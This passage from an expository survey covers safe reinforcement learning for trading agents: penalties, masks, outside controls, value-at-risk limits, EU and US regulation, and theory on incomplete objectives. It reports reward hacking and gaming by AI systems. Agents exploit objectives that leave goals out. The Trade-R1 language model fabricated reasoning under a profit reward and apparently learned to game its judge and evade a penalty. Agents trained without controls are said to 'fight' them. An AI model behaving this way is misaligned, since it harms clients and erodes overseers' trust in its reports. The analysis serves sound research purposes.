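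The survey also reports a proof that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so at the right price, the priced problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. This does not guarantee that training at that price produces a policy within the budget. In the example of the $12 lot, suppose the opportunity comes once a day and the budget is 0.1 breaches a day. The best policy within the budget takes the extra lot on one day in ten, chosen at random, and earns an average of $1.20 a day from it. At a price of $12, the priced problem is also worth $1.20 a day, but the agent is indifferent between breaching and not breaching. At a slightly lower price it always breaches, and at a slightly higher price it never does. During training, the multiplier can stay close to $12 while the policy switches between always and never breaching. The average breach rate over training is then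 within the budget, but the firm deploys only one policy, which may breach every day.

The budget also covers an average, and averages can hide a great deal. Suppose the firm limits the agent's average position to 1,000 shares. The agent can comply by holding 500 shares for 99% of the time and 50,500 for the remaining 1%:

0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 50,500 = 1,000

In a six-hour session, 1% of the time is 3.6 minutes. If the price falls by €1 in those minutes, the loss is €50,500 instead of the €1,000 that the firm probably had in mind. An agent would have a reason to trade like this if its best opportunities came in short bursts, for example just before the close.

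Limiting the average *squared* position to 1,000² rules out this pattern, but still lets the agent hold about 8,700 shares 1% of the time. A better cost is 1 whenever the position exceeds 1,000 shares and 0 otherwise, with a budget of zero. Since this cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if breaches have zero probability, so in theory this is a hard constraint. In training, however, κ keeps rising as long as breaches occur, and a finite number of simulated days cannot rule out further breaches. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ at 0.99, a breach 500 steps into the day counts less than 1% as much toward the budget as one at the start, so the agent can comply partly by breaching later.

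Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) object in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* that a bound on expected cost creates an exchange rate between breaches and returns. A real mandate has no such rate, because a good quarter does not excuse a breach.

### Masks and projections

A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. With m(s, a) equal to 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, the policy becomes

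π′(a | s) = m(s, a)·π(a | s) / Σ_b m(s, b)·π(b | s)

Forbidden actions get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the allowed actions are rescaled to sum to one, keeping their original proportions. The agent cannot exceed the limit however large the profit, so it cannot choose the $12 lot.

Agents that learn action values need the mask in a second place. When such an agent updates the value of an action, it adds the reward to the value of the best action in the next state. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, restricts that search to allowed actions:

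target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), over allowed actions a′ only

If the program masks forbidden actions when choosing an action but not when computing the learning target, it can value a state at 50 because of a forbidden action, even though the best allowed action there is worth 20. The agent never tries the forbidden action, so experience never corrects the estimate. The agent may then learn to seek out states at the edge of its limits.

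Masks suit a short list of actions. When the action is a set of portfolio weights, the program can use projection, which replaces the agent's proposal a with the closest allowed one:

a′ = the allowed w that minimises ‖w − a‖²

If an agent proposes 90% shares and 10% bonds, and the cap on shares is 80%, the portfolio becomes 80% shares and 20% bonds. But during training, proposals of 85%, 90% and 99% shares all produce the same portfolio and reward, so the agent gets no signal that it should propose less.

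Both methods apply only to what the program checks, and only when the check runs. If a stock's price rises, a holding can grow from 19% to 21% of the fund without an order, and a program that checks only orders will miss the breach of a 20% cap.

Training and deployment can also follow different rules. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints*, study an investor who may not short, meaning sell borrowed shares. Their agent explores with random portfolio weights centred on an allowed portfolio, so a trial can break the rule. After training, the agent uses the centre, which obeys the rule. *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems for a Markov Regime-Switching System* (2026) proves for a related problem that training can recover the best allowed policy even if the exploring policy breaks the limit.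 Breaking the limit is harmless in a simulator, but a firm could not let the agent explore this way with a client's money.

### Controls outside the agent

An outside control is a separate program between the agent and the exchange. It forwards an order only if

g(s, a) ≤ L

where g might be the order's value or the position it could create, and L is the limit. The control may also halt the agent when the day's loss reaches some amount D. It works the same way however the agent was trained, and the agent's developers need not have access to it.

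However, a halt only stops orders, so losses can continue. If the firm halts its market maker after a €50,000 loss, the shares it still holds can fall further. A halt can also break another limit. If the control stops the pension fund's agent at two o'clock with 40,000 shares unsold, the client misses the deadline unless a person takes over.

An agent trained without the control may respond badly to it, for example by sending the same blocked order every second. Yıldız and colleagues consider this kind of control non-negotiable in production, but warn that a policy trained without the limits "fights" it. They recommend also training the agent to respect the limits, so that the control is rarely triggered.

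| Method | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Breaches occur and cost reward | No guarantee; the agent breaches where the gain exceeds the penalty |
| Constrained decision process | Breaches occur while the price adjusts | At best, average cost within the budget in markets like those in training |
| Mask or projection | No action breaks a tested limit, if the program applies it while the agent explores | The same, if the program stays in place and its data are correct |
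| Outside control | No guarantee, unless the simulator includes it | No order that fails the test reaches the exchange |

### Why a value-at-risk limit can deepen the worst losses

None of these methods helps if the limit itself is badly chosen. A value-at-risk limit requires final wealth W to stay above a floor F with high probability:

P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, work out how an investor who maximises expected utility would meet this limit. The investor can trade continuously and buy protection against any outcome. Protection against the worst outcomes is the most expensive relative to their probability, because money is scarcest in those outcomes. The limit allows outcomes with a total probability of α to go unprotected, so the investor chooses the worst ones.

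An invented example shows how this deepens the loss. An investor has €100 and logarithmic utility. The coming year has a 75% chance of being good, a 20% chance of being poor and a 5% chance of bringing a crash. A contract that pays €1 only in a good year costs 60 cents. The same contract for a poor year costs 28 cents, and for a crash 12 cents. The table shows the investor's best final wealth under different limits.

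| Limit | Good year | Poor year | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €125.0 | €71.4 | €41.7 |
| At least €90 with 95% probability | €116.9 | €90.0 | €39.0 |
| Shortfalls below €90 worth at most €4 today | €113.3 | €90.0 | €56.7 |
| At least €90 always | €106.7 | €90.0 | €90.0 |

Raising wealth in a poor year to €90 costs €5.20, which the investor pays for by cutting wealth by 6.5% in the other two cases, including the crash. The value-at-risk limit therefore makes large losses rarer but increases the crash loss from €58.30 to €61.00.

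A second danger is that the limit can increase risk-taking after markets fall. In Basak and Shapiro's model, an investor who could still end up above or below the floor at that point buys more shares than one with no limit, hoping to get back above it. A trading agent under the same limit could learn to make its largest bets after a morning of losses.

Basak and Shapiro also study the limit in the table's third row, which caps the present value of shortfalls below the floor. Under this limit, the investor never holds a larger proportion of shares than an unconstrained one. Over the parameter values they tried, losses in the worst states were between 1% and 1,505% larger under the value-at-risk limit than under the shortfall limit. Compared with having no limit, however, the value-at-risk limit increased those losses by only 1% to 10%. The stronger case against the value-at-risk limit is that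 it provides so little protection in the worst states, where a client would most expect it.

The result also depends on the market model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find that the problem is less severe when prices can jump, because the investor then moves towards protecting every outcome. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that investors who manage value at risk tend to make the whole market less volatile, but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses.

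A limit on CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, does restrict the size of crash losses. For a loss L and the worst 5% of cases, a standard formula is

CVaR = min over z of { z + E[max(0, L − z)] / 0.05 }

In the example, the crash makes up exactly the worst 5% of outcomes, so CVaR is €58.30 without a limit and €61.00 under the value-at-risk limit. A CVaR cap of €45 would force the investor to keep at least €55 in a crash. Because the formula is an average, designers can also use it as the cost in a constrained decision process, with z as one more number to learn.

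But a CVaR limit, like the limit on the average position, constrains only an average, so individual losses can exceed it. A CVaR of €45 allows losses of €40 in four-fifths of the worst cases and €65 in the remaining fifth. Basak and Shapiro's alternative measure differs from CVaR because it uses a fixed floor and weights losses by the price of protection, so their figures do not show how well a CVaR limit would work.

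### Constrained agents in trading tests

Yıldız and colleagues compared several ways of imposing a six-rule mandate. The rules set minimum and maximum holdings of shares, bonds and commodities, capped concentration, and changed with market conditions. For example, the portfolio had to hold at least 40% shares in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis. A separate statistical model labelled each day as bull, bear or crisis.

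The agents divided a portfolio among ten exchange-traded funds every day. They trained on data from June 2005 to the end of 2020, and the test ran from January 2021 to May 2026. One agent had no constraint and another lost reward for breaches. The researchers' own method left the reward alone and added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss − w × log P

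P is the estimated probability that the policy's own actions satisfy all six rules, averaged over eight sampled actions. Each rule contributes a smooth score, so a small improvement in a bad portfolio still raises the score. Results for the learned policies are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
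| No constraint | 96.2% | 100% | 116% | 0.76 |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Safety term in the loss, w = 0.15 | 4.8% | 25.2% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, no learning | 7.2% | 100% | 70% | 0.88 |
| Equal weights projected onto the limits | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |

The rule in the last row, which uses no learning, complied every day and had a higher Sharpe ratio than any trained agent. The test charged no trading costs, which probably inflated the unconstrained agents' results most because they traded more.

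The safety term clearly outperformed the penalty, but it also trades breaches against returns, at a rate set by its weight w, although Yıldız and colleagues say it does not. Raising w from 0.01 to 0.15 cut breaches from 22.9% to 4.8% of days, with most of the improvement near the low end of that range. They report only one penalty weight, and a higher one might have narrowed the gap. The figures also apply only when the agent takes the policy's average action, because sampling actions at random from the policy produces more breaches.

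About a third of the remaining breaches on crisis days came from the delay in recognising a crisis. When the researchers made the rules for different market conditions overlap, breaches fell to zero, but the agent had found one portfolio that satisfied every version of the rules and almost stopped responding to the market. The difference in its shareholding between conditions shrank from 26 percentage points to 1. A perfect compliance record therefore does not show that a client's rules make the portfolio more defensive in a crisis, as they are meant to.

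Yıldız and colleagues identify a 2025 study by Enkhsaikhan and Jo as the closest earlier work and cite it as evidence that unconstrained agents routinely break portfolio risk limits. The study applied a Lagrange-multiplier method to these limits.

Saidd's foreign-exchange study combines a mask with penalties. The agent trades euros against dollars every hour and chooses from ten actions, such as opening, reducing or reversing a position. The mask removes actions that would exceed the available margin (the collateral for borrowed money) or add to a position too many times. The program checks each order again before execution and replaces it with "hold" if the order fails the check. The penalties are part of the reward, which is a weighted sum of eleven parts. The program logs each part at every step so that a researcher can see which one drove a decision.

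Saidd switched on these parts in seven stages. With profit alone, the agent returned 28% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.41. With all eleven, it returned 57% with a ratio of 0.77, but along the way the ratio fell to 0.24 at the second stage and to 0.41 at the sixth. A version with only three actions returned 33% with a ratio of 2.43, and its largest fall was 0.3%, compared with 2.3% for the full version.

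One penalty does not seem to have worked as intended. Saidd considered adding to a losing position more dangerous than adding to a winning one, and gave it a penalty weight of 0.12 instead of 0.05. The average depth of additions to losing positions was nevertheless higher with every penalty active (0.169) than with profit alone (0.121). This is what one would expect if the penalty were too small to deter the agent, as in the $12 example, but a single training run is not enough to establish that.

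All of Saidd's results come from one random seed and the training data, so they do not show how the agent would perform in new markets. In another experiment, an agent that could add to both winning and losing positions returned only 13%, although it appears to have had the same actions as the agent that returned 57%. Saidd did not run the agent without the mask. The study therefore shows how to build these controls but does not establish how much they help.

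### Controls the law already requires

Regulators make some of these choices for the firm. Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls, trading limits and tested systems. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 19.7.2016* (2016), which became Regulation 2017/589.

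Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm that leads to order execution, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments; the price, value and number of orders; the strategy's positions; and the number of trading venues.

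Once the algorithm is live, Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires checks on every order before it reaches a venue, including price bands and maximum order values and volumes. Other provisions require real-time monitoring and surveillance for market abuse. Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all venues, but it does not require the firm to close positions it already holds.

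These duties are awkward to meet with an agent that keeps learning. The firm must record every material change to its trading software, along with who made and approved it. Retraining can alter every parameter in the network, so it is probably safest to treat it as a substantial update and test the agent again. The firm would find it very hard to meet these duties if the agent updated itself during the trading day.

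In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. The firm must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. The rule does not specify a kill function or a testing procedure for algorithms, but 2015 guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, covers both.

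These are the requirements as originally adopted, and firms must comply with the current versions. The requirements mainly protect markets and firms, so they don't cover most of a client's mandate. For example, a small buy order from the pension fund's agent would pass the usual price, size and credit checks, so the broker still needs its own rule against buying.

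## What happens when the objective leaves something out

Suppose the pension fund's broker finds that its agent has been selling shares badly. At least four different faults could have caused this, so the broker cannot tell from the poor result alone what to fix.

### Four faults that look alike

- **Omitted goal:** The reward counts the price of each sale and stops at the close. The agent sells heavily in the last few minutes, so the fund's next order starts from a depressed price.
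- **Wrong weight:** The reward covers every goal, but an employee has entered twice the client's true risk aversion. The agent sells faster than the client would want.
- **Simulator flaw:** The simulator fills a passive order as soon as the price reaches it and ignores the orders ahead of it in the queue. The agent learns to wait for trades that a real exchange won't give it, and ends up dumping unsold shares near the close.
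- **Learning error:** The reward and the simulator are both sound, but training stopped too early. The agent sells at a steady pace, although a faster start would have earned it more reward.

A reward is misspecified if it omits a goal or gives goals the wrong weights. Simulator flaws and learning errors are separate problems that can occur even when the reward is specified correctly.

To find the fault, the broker can take a schedule that would suit the client better and score it with the agent's reward, both in the simulator and on real orders.

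| Fault | Agent's reward in the simulator, compared with the better schedule | Agent's reward on real orders | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted goal | Higher | Higher | Add the goal or a constraint |
| Wrong weight | Higher | Higher | The weight |
| Simulator flaw | Higher | Lower | The simulator |
| Learning error | Lower | Usually lower | The training |

The comparison on real orders is slow because prices are noisy. The earlier schedules A and B, for instance, differ by 3 basis points in average cost, and the broker would need about 190 orders on each to tell that difference from chance.

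The table does not show whether the objective omits a goal or gives one the wrong weight. To find out, the broker can check whether any change to the existing weights would make the better schedule score higher. If two schedules get the same price and carry the same risk, but only one leaves the market depressed, no weights on price and risk will make their scores differ.

More training fixes only the learning error, and it can expose the other faults, because an agent trained for a short time may not have found the flaw yet. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated running robot that discovered a cartwheel, which outperformed its earlier movements by so much that it broke the simulator.

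### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an omitted goal becomes costly. In their model, a person gives a robot an objective, and the robot changes the world to suit it. The state of the world is a list of L attributes that the person values. They assume that:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
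- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective never changes. It rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot moves through feasible states and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible value of its objective.

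If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be harmless. But for any utility level u, however low, the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to u or below if just one ignored attribute has a low enough floor. The main theorem is that this holds for every incomplete objective if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction has to make the world either impossible or bad.

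The proof uses the same swap. Among the feasible states worth at least u, compactness guarantees that one scores highest on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can raise its score further by giving up a little of an ignored attribute. The new state must therefore be worth less than u, and the robot's score will eventually exceed that of every state worth at least u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition that is easy to recognise in trading. The utility gained per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as an attribute grows, as with diminishing returns. Each attribute must also contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit of an attribute must use at least some minimum amount of resources.

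### The theorem on a trading desk

Suppose a desk has four units of capital. It puts x into positions that earn a return and keeps y as cash, for days when nobody will buy those positions. If the desk borrows, y is negative. The limit is x + y ≤ 4, and the mandate's score is

U = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y)

This invented example meets the sufficient condition. The firm rewards its agent only for return, which rises with x.

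| Capital in positions, x | Cash reserve, y | Mandate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 8 | −4 | −52.60 |

The agent starts in the top row and earns more reward with every step down. At first the firm benefits too, so early results would make the reward look well chosen. Beyond the third row, each step does the mandate more harm than good. The agent stops only at its borrowing limit, which is the floor on y.

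The same problem can arise with unrewarded goals other than cash. A fund that stops buying crash protection adds the saved premium to its return but takes on tail risk. A dealer that exploits every client when they are most vulnerable earns more now but damages a reputation that took years to build.

The theorem applies only where such a trade-off exists, so the agent is dangerous to the goals that compete with its reward. If revealing the pension fund's order also lowers the price, the agent gains nothing by giving up secrecy, and rewarding it for price protects both the price and the secrecy.

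The size of the loss depends on how far the trade-off continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a website whose utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. When the objective contains only two of them, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1 instead of the best possible 20. The loss is limited because pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, so strictly the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Borrowing has no such stopping point, so a trading desk needs an explicit limit on it.

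### Reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define the problem without attributes or resources. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true objective, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no such change exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

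Some omissions pass this test. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, despite omitting the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

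This tolerance disappears once an agent can choose actions at random. On the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true objective does, or be trivial and give them all the same score. (Skalse and colleagues prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions.)

The reward and the mandate can rank individual policies the same way but disagree about a mixture of them. Suppose policy A scores 10 on both, B scores 6 on the reward and 7 on the mandate, and C scores 0 on both. Both measures rank A above B and B above C. Now let the agent follow A on 65% of days and C on the rest. This mixture scores 6.5 on both, so it ranks above B on the reward but below B on the mandate. Some mixture causes a disagreement like this whenever the two scores are not in exact proportion. Limiting the agent to policies that are nearly deterministic, or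 nearly optimal for either the reward or the mandate, does not help.

This means that practically every reward a trading firm could write is hackable, so the label is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. The definition also treats a policy that earns high reward but serves the mandate poorly the same as one that serves the mandate very well but earns little reward, although the second does no harm if training never finds it.

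*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical test for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a broker, the natural base policy is the execution algorithm that the agent is meant to replace. The broker still needs a way to score the whole mandate, including whatever the agent's reward left out.

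### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) put a lower bound on the information that a safe reward must contain. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. In their model, the designer fixes the reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward.

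Here, "catastrophe" means an average true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between two reference values. The upper one is what a policy can achieve without any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes, such as a policy that makes a robot fall over and lie still. The lower one is V̄ + σ̄/2, where V̄ is the average true reward achieved by an expert agent that maximises a reward unrelated to those wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation.

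The theorem says that an agent can reach V† only if its reward carries at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

(1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

where D(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The number p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The largest of these averages is p.

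If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. The number is large because the reward has to identify a long list of good outcomes, in case some turn out to be unattainable.

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. This assumption fits trading poorly, because a loss of €1.01 million is about as bad as a loss of €1 million. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes the groups are independent of each other. The bound then depends on how easily an agent can reach a group. If p is 0.5, the example above needs fewer than five bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that real groups would usually be hard to reach, but their example is a coding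 agent, and they do not prove the claim for markets.

They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, there is a reward and a degree of optimisation that let the agent beat the uninformed policy. The proof shows only that such a combination exists, so a firm cannot use it to choose a reward or decide when to stop training.

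The paper proves that, under strong assumptions about the agent and the world, a fixed reward for outcomes can be safe only if it contains a great deal of information. It does not prove that a trading agent with an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe. The theorem also doesn't cover a direct ban on an action such as posting buy orders, because a ban is not a reward for outcomes.

### Why human traders need fewer instructions

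*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward with an employment or sales contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible situation, but economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably did not mean it to apply if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

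Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in rewards. The trading examples below are invented.

| Why contracts have gaps | A similar gap in a trading reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | The designers never imagined that the agent would buy shares for a client who wants to sell |
| Drafting takes time and money | Modelling how clients remember bad treatment would cost more than the project |
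| A court cannot verify some facts | No data show whether other traders have guessed the order |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The firm plans to revise the reward after six months |
| A third party will settle unusual cases | The firm expects its compliance staff to step in |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, rather than the result of carelessness.

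Incomplete contracts between people still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A trader told only to "sell 100,000 shares by the close" also knows that the client doesn't want the order to leak. The trader can ask colleagues for guidance, and the risk of losing a reputation or a licence affects the trader's behaviour whether or not the contract mentions it.

An agent trained from scratch learns only from its reward, constraints and training environment, so these sanctions do not affect it unless its designers build them in. Its advantage over an employee is that it brings no private interests to the job, and its designers can rewrite its reward once they notice that something is missing.

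### How fund managers exploit performance measures

Norms and sanctions do not always restrain people, especially when a bonus depends on a performance figure. In 2001 the economist Andrew Lo described an imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, whose manager needed no skill. The fund sold put options on the S&P 500, which insure the buyer against a fall in share prices. It collected premiums each month, and its returns looked excellent as long as the market did not crash.

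Such a strategy scores well on the usual measures. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the option positions that produce the highest expected Sharpe ratio for a trader with no forecasting ability. *Performance Maximization* does the same for alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain. The strategy with the highest alpha for a given risk is a variant of holding the benchmark and selling options on it.

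Goetzmann and his co-authors also looked for a measure that a manager could not exploit, in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2002). Their solution is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ) )

where r is the fund's return in each period, r_f is the safe return, Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ is the investor's risk aversion. It is a certainty equivalent for a record of returns, because a fund that beat the safe asset by a steady Θ a year, continuously compounded, would get the same score. With ρ at 3, a period in which the fund loses 40% counts 2.8 times as much in the average as a period with no gain or loss. The version published in 2007 adds that manipulation can substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive.

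As a simple version of the option-selling fund, suppose a strategy has a 99% chance of gaining 1% each month and a 1% chance of losing 40%, and that the safe return is zero. The chance that a five-year backtest contains no loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

| Losses in 60 months | Probability | Total return | Annual Sharpe ratio | Θ per year, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 82% | Infinite | 11.9% |
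| One | 33% | 8% | 0.21 | −6.1% |
| Two | 10% | −36% | −0.17 | −23.7% |
| Long-run values | | | 0.50 | 1.0% |

In the long run, Θ shows that the strategy is barely worth having for an investor with a ρ of 3. With a ρ of 4, Θ falls to −2.9%, so the investor should prefer the safe asset. A manager cannot expect to raise Θ by rearranging risks, but Θ cannot count a loss that has not happened yet. More than half of all five-year records contain none of the strategy's rare losses, and in those records Θ is as misleading as the Sharpe ratio. A firm would need about 25 years of monthly data for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loss.

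An agent trained on a record without losses would see a guaranteed return of 1% a month. If its reward rises with profit and it can borrow, it has an incentive to borrow to enlarge its position. At 2.5 times the original position, the first bad month wipes out the fund. The reward could be sound in this case, because the fault lies in a training history that leaves out the crash. But if the reward is for average profit, even a history that includes crashes would not stop the agent from borrowing, because the strategy still makes 0.59% a month on average.

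Paying for performance is harder than measuring it. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without any skill can exploit every pay scheme designed to reward superior results. They still capture a substantial share of the fees when the investor postpones payment, claws back bonuses or imposes penalties. AlphaPortfolio, the portfolio-building system described earlier, took much more risk when its reward was a manager's pay than when it was the Sharpe ratio. A firm does not have to pay its agent, though, so it can use a manipulation-proof measure directly. One way is to give the agent

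[(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

as its reward for each period. This deals with the choice of measure, but goals such as reputation and lawful conduct would still be missing.

### What noisy market rewards did to a language model

Language models learn from human writing before anyone trains them to trade, which might make them better at filling gaps in an objective. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such a model when its reward is market profit. The model, Qwen3-8B, is fairly small and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each day it read a long summary of financial news and picked shares. Its reward was their return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of a Chinese share index.

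The researchers trained the model on Chinese news from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025. A second language model scored how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together, from 0 to 1. Two further versions included this score in the reward. One added twice the score to the return, and the other used it to increase profits and reduce losses in the reward when the reasoning was sound. Results for the trained models are averages over five runs.

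| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 0.225 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Reasoning score added | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Return scaled by reasoning score | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

With the market reward alone, the Chinese return rose by five percentage points, while the reasoning score fell by half and invented claims became about twelve times as common. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model learned to favour shares that had done well during training and then made up reasons for choosing them. The reward did not require those reasons to be true, so it omitted a goal that matters to a broker that has to explain its trades. The reported profit would not have revealed this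 omission.

The American results point to a learning error rather than a gap in the objective. The return fell from 16.9% to 12.6%, even though the training rewarded return. What the model learned about Chinese shares in one year did not carry over.

Including the reasoning score fixed the explanations in China, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the same kind of score served as both reward and test. The trained model may partly have learned to write what the judge scores highly. In the US, none of the trained versions earned as much as the untrained model, though the best of them trailed it by a small amount compared with the variation between runs. The test covered only four months of rising markets, so it provides little evidence of how any of these models would handle a crash.

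Repairing an objective can easily create a new gap. In one failed attempt, Sun and colleagues multiplied the return by the reasoning score. For a 4% loss, a score of 0.9 then gives a reward of −3.6 and a score of 0.3 gives −1.2, so bad reasoning reduces the penalty. The average score was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned to evade the penalty, although poorly reasoned picks may also just lose money more often. Their final formula multiplies losses by 2 minus the score, so bad reasoning increases the penalty.

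### Do limits and supervision keep the damage small?

A trading firm can reasonably reply that its agents work with limited capital, their orders end within hours, and people check the results every day. Each of these safeguards violates a different assumption of the incomplete-objective theorem.

Capital limits raise the floor on how far the agent can run down the firm's cash, so that reaching it no longer does serious harm. In the trading-desk example, a ban on borrowing raises the worst score from −52.60 to 0.98. The agent still uses up the whole cash reserve, so the firm does no better than if it had left its capital idle. A rule that the reserve must never fall below 2 works much better, because the agent then chooses the best row in the table even though its objective still leaves out cash. But whoever sets the rule has to know that cash is the missing goal and roughly how much is enough.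 Other goals, such as reputation, have no equivalent of a margin requirement.

Ending the reward at the market close does not limit how far an agent optimises its objective, because the optimisation happens in training. It can even leave a goal out of the objective. An agent that trades for six hours may have practised on millions of simulated orders, and if it took months to find a flaw, it will still exploit that flaw from the first minute of trading. Stopping training early does limit optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues recommend it as one safeguard, though it reduces performance somewhat.

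Daily supervision allows the objective to change, and the theory offers some support for this approach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who can switch off the robot or change its objective at regular intervals. If the robot may severely damage an attribute left out of its objective in exchange for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is never to switch it on. If the robot wastes no resources, the person can do better by always rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. Utility then rises with every round, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews.

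That guarantee requires a supervisor who can see every attribute, including those the reward ignores. A daily report shows cash and positions, so a supervisor of the desk in the example could change the objective when the reserve reached 2. But with the strategy that gains 1% a month, the same supervisor would see nothing wrong until the month it lost 40%. Speed is also a problem, because an agent that acts every second makes thousands of decisions before anyone reads the report.

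## Market manipulation by agents rewarded only for profit

Researchers have tested the effect of leaving lawful conduct out of a trading reward more directly than the effect of leaving out any other goal. They place an agent rewarded only for profit in a simulated market and see whether it starts to manipulate prices.

Market manipulation means trading or placing orders in a way that gives other people a false picture of supply, demand or price. It takes several forms:

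- **Spoofing:** placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, so that others see demand or supply that isn't there.
- **Pump-and-dump:** buying to push the price up, then selling at the higher price to the people this attracts.
- **Wash trading:** trading with oneself to create the appearance of activity.
- **Benchmark manipulation:** moving a reference price, such as the closing price, on which other payments depend.

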